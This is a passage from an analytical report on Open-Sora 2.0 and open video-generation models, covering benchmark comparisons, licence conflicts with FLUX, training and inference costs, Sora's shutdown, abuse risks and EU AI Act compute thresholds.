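The standard has risen considerably since then. OpenAI's announcement *Sora 2 发布* (September 2025) describes a model that generates dialogue and sound effects synchronized with the video. ByteDance released Seedance 2.5 on 31 July 2026, raising the maximum length of a single clip from 15 seconds to 30, according to *全球首个千亿级MoE视频模型开源！Sand.ai给视频生成Scaling找了条新路* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. A 30-second clip is about six times as long as one from Open-Sora 2.0.

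Researchers' tests have also moved to longer videos. *VTR-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models render written text in video, set the length at 10 seconds for every model, open or closed. It did not test Open-Sora 2.0, which was trained to produce videos half that long.

Zhang and colleagues' Sci-VBench, from August 2026, compares open and closed models more broadly. Experts wrote 1,253 prompts on 60 subjects, from astrophysics to public policy. Each prompt describes a starting situation but not what should happen next, so the model has to get the mechanism right by itself. Experts rated clips from all 16 models on 150 of the prompts, using a scale of 1 to 5. Open-Sora 2.0 was not included. The table shows seven of the 16 models.

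| Model | Access | Visual quality | Scientific correctness | Average of four criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Omni-Flash | Closed | 3.76 | 3.06 | 3.18 |
| Seedance 2.0 | Closed | 3.73 | 2.68 | 2.94 |
| Sora 2 | Closed | 3.40 | 2.24 | 2.68 |
| Wan 2.6 | Closed | 3.42 | 1.58 | 2.52 |
| MiniMax-H3 | Open | 3.64 | 1.54 | 2.58 |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | Open | 3.45 | 1.21 | 2.34 |
| CogVideoX1.5-5B | Open | 2.68 | 1.19 | 1.93 |

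The best open model, MiniMax-H3, nearly matches the best closed models on visual quality and beats Sora 2. On scientific correctness, it scores about half as high as Gemini-Omni-Flash. Part of that gap may come from prompt rewriting rather than the video model. When Zhang and colleagues had a language model restate the prompts in more concrete visual terms, an automatic judge's score for HunyuanVideo-1.5's scientific correctness rose by 51.7%. A closed service could be doing something similar without users seeing it. Even with the rewritten prompts, HunyuanVideo-1.5 still scored well below the best closed model.

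CogVideoX1.5 is a rough guide to how Open-Sora 2.0 would rank in Sci-VBench. The two scored almost the same in PhyWorldBench, at 16.3% and 17.0%, and Gu and colleagues criticised both for warped shapes and jittery motion. CogVideoX1.5-5B came second to last in Sci-VBench, so Open-Sora 2.0 would probably finish near the bottom too. It is therefore not at commercial level now, whatever level it reached in March 2025.

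Good output doesn't guarantee a viable product either. OpenAI shut Sora down on 26 April 2026. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Sora cost an estimated $1 million a day to run and that its daily users had fallen from about 1 million to under 500,000.

### Whether a business may use it

HPC-AI Tech labels the download Apache 2.0, a licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the material. But Open-Sora 2.0 started from FLUX.1 [dev], and Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 [dev] Non-Commercial License* allows only non-commercial use of FLUX and any "Derivative". It defines a derivative as any modified version, including a "customized or fine-tuned version", or any work based on FLUX.

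Open-Sora 2.0 seems to fit that definition. The licence sets no threshold beyond which a modified model stops being a derivative, even if one could argue that more than 100,000 training steps on video turned FLUX's weights into something new.

If the model is a derivative of FLUX, HPC-AI Tech cannot grant all the rights in the Apache licence. Anyone who distributes a derivative must pass on the FLUX licence and may not add terms that conflict with it, as Apache's permission to sell does. The download also includes an unmodified copy of FLUX, which the FLUX licence covers whether or not the model is a derivative.

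Companies may still test the model and do non-commercial research with it outside production. They may not use it to earn revenue, serve customers or train other models for commercial use.

It is less clear whether users may sell the finished videos. The licence lets them use the output "for any purpose (including for commercial purposes)", unless another clause forbids it. But it defines non-commercial use as use that brings in no direct or indirect payment from the model "or its output". The licence could therefore be read as letting a studio sell a clip it has made, or as forbidding the studio to make a clip in order to sell it.

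The download also includes HunyuanVideo's autoencoder, which remains under a third set of terms, the Tencent Hunyuan Community License, despite the Apache label. This license permits commercial use but doesn't apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea, and companies with more than 100 million monthly users need separate permission from Tencent.

HPC-AI Tech may have a private agreement with Black Forest Labs. It is also unclear whether copyright protects model weights, and how far the FLUX licence binds someone who downloaded Open-Sora 2.0 in good faith under the Apache label. Given this uncertainty, a careful business would ask Black Forest Labs for a commercial licence. Black Forest Labs could refuse or charge a fee, which would come on top of the $200,000.

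## How cheap training affects the spread of video generation

HPC-AI Tech says it wants to "democratize access" to video generation. Access could mean being able to train a video model, obtain its weights, adapt it to a new purpose, or afford the clips it generates. A low training cost directly affects only the first of these. The others depend mostly on whether developers publish their weights and how efficiently the models run.

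### Training a model

A university laboratory or a small company can pay about $200,000 for the final training run of an 11-billion-parameter video model. Many could not afford the $1 million that HPC-AI Tech estimates for Step-Video-T2V. More groups can therefore become developers, though the change is smaller than the fivefold difference in price would imply. Clips, captions and engineers probably cost more than the GPUs, and a team that can pay for those can often find more money for computing. The new developers are probably groups that already had engineers but lacked GPUs.

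The low cost also depended on what others had already published. HPC-AI Tech could skip the image stage because Black Forest Labs had released FLUX, so open weights led to cheap training at least as much as cheap training led to open weights. If the makers of strong image models stop releasing them, newcomers will have to start from older ones or pay for the image stage themselves.

### Getting the weights

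Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody else has to pay for the training run, whatever it cost. A recent example is H3, which the Chinese company MiniMax released on 3 August 2026. 钟 (2026) reports in *MiniMax H3多模态模型正式开源，16家芯片厂商同日完成适配* that H3 generates up to 15 seconds of video with stereo sound, at up to 2K resolution. According to 江 (2026), in *英伟达团队下场！国产视频模型开源，硅谷公司上门谈授权*, it had more than 24 million downloads and over 300 public derivative models in just over three weeks.

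Download counts include repeat and automated downloads, so H3 must have far fewer users than downloads. The derivative models are better evidence that people use the weights. Comfy Org, the team behind a popular program for running image and video models, reduced the memory H3 needs, and the creator of the Redis database wrote a version for Macs. Pika, a US company that had trained its own video models, released one built on H3, which suggests that even a company that knows how to train a model may prefer to start from someone else's.

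MiniMax can afford to give H3 away because it sells access through its own service and charges some companies for licences. Companies with annual revenue above $20 million from commercial products and services need written permission, as does anyone in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. These terms limit lawful use but don't prevent people from copying the files.

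A low training cost could still influence the decision to publish. A company loses less by giving away a model that cost $200,000 than one that cost $20 million, and as more teams become able to train a model, it matters less if one of them keeps its own private. HPC-AI Tech also sells GPU time and training software, so a free model advertises its business. But a low cost is not necessary for publication, since StepFun published Step-Video-T2V even though it cost several times as much to train.

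### Adapting a model

Adapting a published model costs very little. In *Fine-Tuning Open Video Generators for Cinematic Scene Synthesis*, Çatay, Bin Vedat and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the 14-billion-parameter Wan 2.1 to reproduce the look of *El Turco*, a historical television film by the Turkish producer Ay Yapım. They used about 40 clips of 2 to 5 seconds each and trained for 3 hours and 12 minutes on a single A100, an older Nvidia GPU. At $2 an hour, that comes to $6.40, about 1/31,000 of the cost of HPC-AI Tech's run.

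They used LoRA, which leaves the model's large weight matrices as they are. For each matrix W that it adapts, LoRA learns two thin matrices, A and B, and adds their product:

W′ = W + ABᵀ

Here A and B had eight columns each. For a W of 5,000 by 5,000, that means training 80,000 numbers instead of 25 million.

In a small study, experts rated the adapted model's clips 1.2 points higher on a five-point scale than the original model's. The original tended to produce generic medieval scenes with some modern costumes. The adapted model kept the film's armour and torchlight consistent, but it had trouble with galloping horses and extreme close-ups of faces. Ay Yapım helped run the study. Some of the reported details don't agree. Çatay and colleagues report 16 minutes of footage, but forty clips of at most five seconds can't add up to that. They also report a training time of about five hours. But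 even if the computing cost were ten times higher, it would still be under $100.

### The price of a clip

In their guide to running Open-Sora 2.0, Zheng and colleagues confirm that its 28-minute generation time is for a single GPU, an H100 or H800, so the estimate of 92 cents a clip holds. In the 20 days it took to train the model, the same 200 or so GPUs could have generated about 217,000 such clips, or about 320 hours of video, for the same cost. Using eight GPUs cuts the wait for a clip to 276 seconds but raises its cost to $1.23. The model needs about 60 gigabytes of GPU memory at this resolution, far more than a home graphics card has.

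By late 2026, open models could generate clips with sound on much cheaper hardware. Researchers from Stanford and former employees of Luma AI built pi-H3 1.5, a faster version of MiniMax H3. In the developers' tests, one RTX 3090, a home graphics card from 2020, generated five seconds of video with sound in 34.6 seconds at 1,344 by 768 pixels and in 14.6 seconds at 864 by 480 pixels, according to 自由時報's *AI影片生成只需2步！pi-H3 1.5登場 RTX 3090約15秒就能生成5秒影片* (2026). These times exclude loading the model and encoding the prompt.

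Most of pi-H3 1.5's speed comes from distillation. Open-Sora 2.0 needs 150 passes through its transformer for each clip, while the distilled pi-H3 1.5 needs as few as two steps. pi-H3 1.5 also produces pixels in the last step without a separate decoder, stores its weights at lower precision and skips some of the comparisons between tokens. Its developers warn that short or loosely written prompts can give worse results than in version 1.0.

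Other models have also become quick to run. *LTX-2.5* (gen-ai.news, 2026) describes an open-weight model from Lightricks that can generate a scene of several shots in one pass and edit real footage. In *Taking Trainium3 to the Track*, Corvoysier (2026) used the model to generate a 10-second clip with sound in 22 to 23 seconds on half of an Amazon server.

| Model | Clip | Hardware | Time | Approximate cost |
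|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Sora 2.0 | 5 seconds, 768 × 768, silent | One H100 or H800 | 1,656 seconds | $0.92 |
| Adapted Wan 2.1 | 4 seconds, 1,280 × 720, silent | One A100 | 187 seconds | $0.10 |
| pi-H3 1.5 | 5 seconds, 1,344 × 768, with sound | One RTX 3090 | 34.6 seconds | Under $0.001 in electricity |
| LTX-2.5 | 10 seconds, with sound | Half a Trainium3 server | 22 to 23 seconds | Not published |
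| MAGI-2 | 30 seconds, 1080p, with sound | The developer's own service | Not published | 15 yuan (about $2) |

The last row fits least well with the idea that cheap training leads to cheap video. MAGI-2, from the Chinese start-up Sand.ai, has more than 40 times as many parameters as Open-Sora 2.0, yet it costs 0.5 yuan per second of video, a tenth of the price of ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, according to 界面's *Sand.ai发布MAGI-2，1080P每秒0.5元* (2026). That is about 7 US cents a second, compared with 17 for running Open-Sora 2.0 on a rented GPU, and the resolution is higher. Sand.ai may be selling below cost to win customers, so its price is weaker evidence than a measured running time.

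A company that sells clips has to recover its training costs, but at high volume this hardly affects the price. For a service that makes a million clips a day, recovering the cost of even a $10 million training run in the first year adds less than 3 cents to each clip.

### What MAGI-2 and Sora add

MAGI-2 is also a test of whether cheap training drives progress in video generation. It ranked first in the world for image-to-video on Artificial Analysis, where viewers vote between pairs of clips, according to 量子位's *顶尖商用级AI视频每秒只要5毛！中国开源新势力拿下全球第一* (2026). Sand.ai reached that rank by scaling up. *MAGI-2* (2026) describes an increase from 114 billion parameters in a preview version to 480 billion, with about 28 billion active for each token, and a rough tripling of the training data to 4 trillion tokens. The average score over four tasks rose from 998.5 to 1,150.3. If the site uses the standard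 Elo scale, viewers would prefer the new version about 71% of the time. Sand.ai also refined the model after its main training and added upscaling to 1080p, so scale alone does not explain the gain.

The final training run of a large model need not be enormously expensive. At six operations per active parameter per token, MAGI-2's main training would have taken about 6.7 × 10²³ operations, which would cost about $1 million at HPC-AI Tech's price and reported efficiency. This leaves out attention, the refinement and the upscaler, so the true figure could be several times higher. Sand.ai had raised $300 million in ten months, according to DoNews' *Sand.ai*, so the computing for one run is probably a small part of what it costs to develop a leading model.

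Sand.ai says it will release open versions soon. At one byte per parameter, the weights would take up 480 gigabytes, 20 times the memory of an RTX 3090, so at first they would mainly help cloud companies and well-equipped laboratories. Home users would benefit more from a smaller or heavily compressed model than from a leading one.

OpenAI's closing of Sora shows how much running costs matter. Sora reportedly cost $1 million a day to run, enough to pay for five Open-Sora 2.0 training runs. OpenAI set the API, the version for developers, to close on 24 September 2026, five months after the app, according to 80 Level's *Sora Was Reportedly Costing OpenAI $1 Million Per Day*. The company explained the decision as "disciplined focus on where we apply that compute", in a statement quoted in Tech Newsday's *OpenAI cuts Sora with $1M-a-day costs to free up resources* (2026), and moved the team to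 research on simulating the world for robotics.

Sacra's *Why Sora failed* puts the cost much higher, at $15 million a day and $1.30 for each 10-second clip. Those figures imply 11.5 million clips a day. That total looks too high, because the app peaked at about a million daily users and free users could make about five clips a day, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. At $1.30 each, $1 million a day would pay for about 770,000 clips, which fits an app of that size much better.

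Cheaper training would not have lowered Sora's running costs or brought back its users. But training competed for the same chips. OpenAI also cancelled training runs for new video models and moved computing to coding and business products, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*. OpenAI might have kept a cheaper run, but it would still have had to pay to serve the model.

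### Wide access and abuse

Open-Sora 2.0 argues, with good reason, that open models foster innovation, creativity and inclusivity. A studio can adapt an open model to its own film without sending the footage to another company, and can keep using it after the developer loses interest. Sora's users, by contrast, lost their tool when OpenAI changed its priorities. Open weights also let outsiders find and fix faults. Nvidia's researchers could diagnose the failed switch to a more compressed latent because they could run the same method on Wan 2.1. And companies that offer the same open model have to compete on price.

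The case against this spread is that the same freedom helps people make sexual deepfakes, child abuse imagery and fraudulent videos. A hosted service can refuse a request, block an account and keep records for the police, but someone running a model at home can remove any filter, and nobody else sees the request. Image-to-video models make this worse because the opening frame can be a photograph of a real person. A single clip can humiliate someone or persuade a relative to send money, even if the model isn't high-quality. The developer also cannot recall copies of a published model that turns out to be dangerous.

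Closed models also cause harm. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator* quotes Sam Gregory, director of Witness, a nonprofit that works against deceptive AI. He is angry about what Sora normalised, and that companies seem to change course for business reasons rather than because of the harm. Sora was a closed service with safeguards, so closed access is not enough to prevent abuse. Counting abusive clips would not show how much open models contribute, because a finished clip often carries no reliable sign of which model made it.

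Cheap training matters for abuse mainly because it makes withholding weights less effective. Abusers don't need to train a model if they can download one, and the more teams can build a capable model, the more likely one of them is to publish it. Open-Sora 2.0 probably added little to the danger, since anyone could already download HunyuanVideo, which performed about as well. The concern is stronger for newer models such as H3, which run on home graphics cards and add sound.

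*Open-Sora 2.0*, a report about making video generation available to everyone, names no specific risk of doing so. The impact statement in its 2026 revision refers to many potential consequences for society, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". This is nearly word for word the stock sentence that ICML, a large machine-learning conference, provides for papers, so it is weak evidence of what the team at HPC-AI Tech believes.

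### Rules based on training compute

Some laws use the amount of computing that went into a model to decide which developers have to meet extra duties. For Open-Sora 2.0, a simple estimate multiplies the GPU time by the H200's peak speed, about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at 16-bit precision, and by the share of that peak the team reports using, about 37% on average:

99,840 hours × 3,600 seconds × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.37 ≈ 1.3 × 10²³ operations

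That is just above a threshold in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which interpret the duties the EU's AI Act places on providers of these models. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison by the law firm Orrick, reports that the Commission first considered 10²².

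But this estimate is uncertain. The 38% reported for the first two stages is a maximum, and if the average over the whole run was below 28%, the total falls below the 10²³ line. Counting operations from the training schedule gives 5 to 7 × 10²², and recomputing intermediate results could add up to a third, which still leaves the total below the line. Open-Sora 2.0 could fall on either side. The line is also only indicative, because a model above it may not be general enough to qualify, and one below it may qualify if it can do a wide range of tasks well.

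Open-Sora 2.0 also started from an existing model, FLUX. Someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original's training compute, and then only has to document the changes. If the Commission treated Open-Sora 2.0 as a modified FLUX, the higher estimate of its training compute would exceed that threshold only if FLUX took less than about 4 × 10²³ operations to train. Black Forest Labs has not published FLUX's training compute.

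If the duties apply, the most important for Open-Sora 2.0 would be to publish a summary of its training content, since HPC-AI Tech names no source for its clips. Providers also need a copyright policy. Those who release a model under a free and open licence are exempt from most of the other paperwork, but the FLUX terms may rule out that exemption for Open-Sora 2.0. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission uses them for enforcement and has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. Models that reached the EU market before 2 August 2025, as Open-Sora 2.0 did, have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

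None of these duties deals directly with deepfakes or fraud. The AI Act requires providers to assess and reduce serious risks only for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training uses more than 10²⁵ operations. At HPC-AI Tech's price and reported efficiency, a training run of that size would cost about $15 million, 75 times as much as Open-Sora 2.0. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold as having systemic risk, but only if their capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

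A compute threshold also fails to cover people who adapt an existing model for abuse, which takes little compute. Even assuming the A100 ran at full speed, the *El Turco* adaptation took fewer than 4 × 10¹⁸ operations, about 1/28,000 of the 10²³ threshold. Adapting a model to imitate a real person would take no more than that, and generating the clips doesn't count as training. Lowering the threshold would bring in more small developers like HPC-AI Tech without reaching the people who misuse their models. Rules aimed at those people have to cover what they make and share, along with the services that host the models and the clips.
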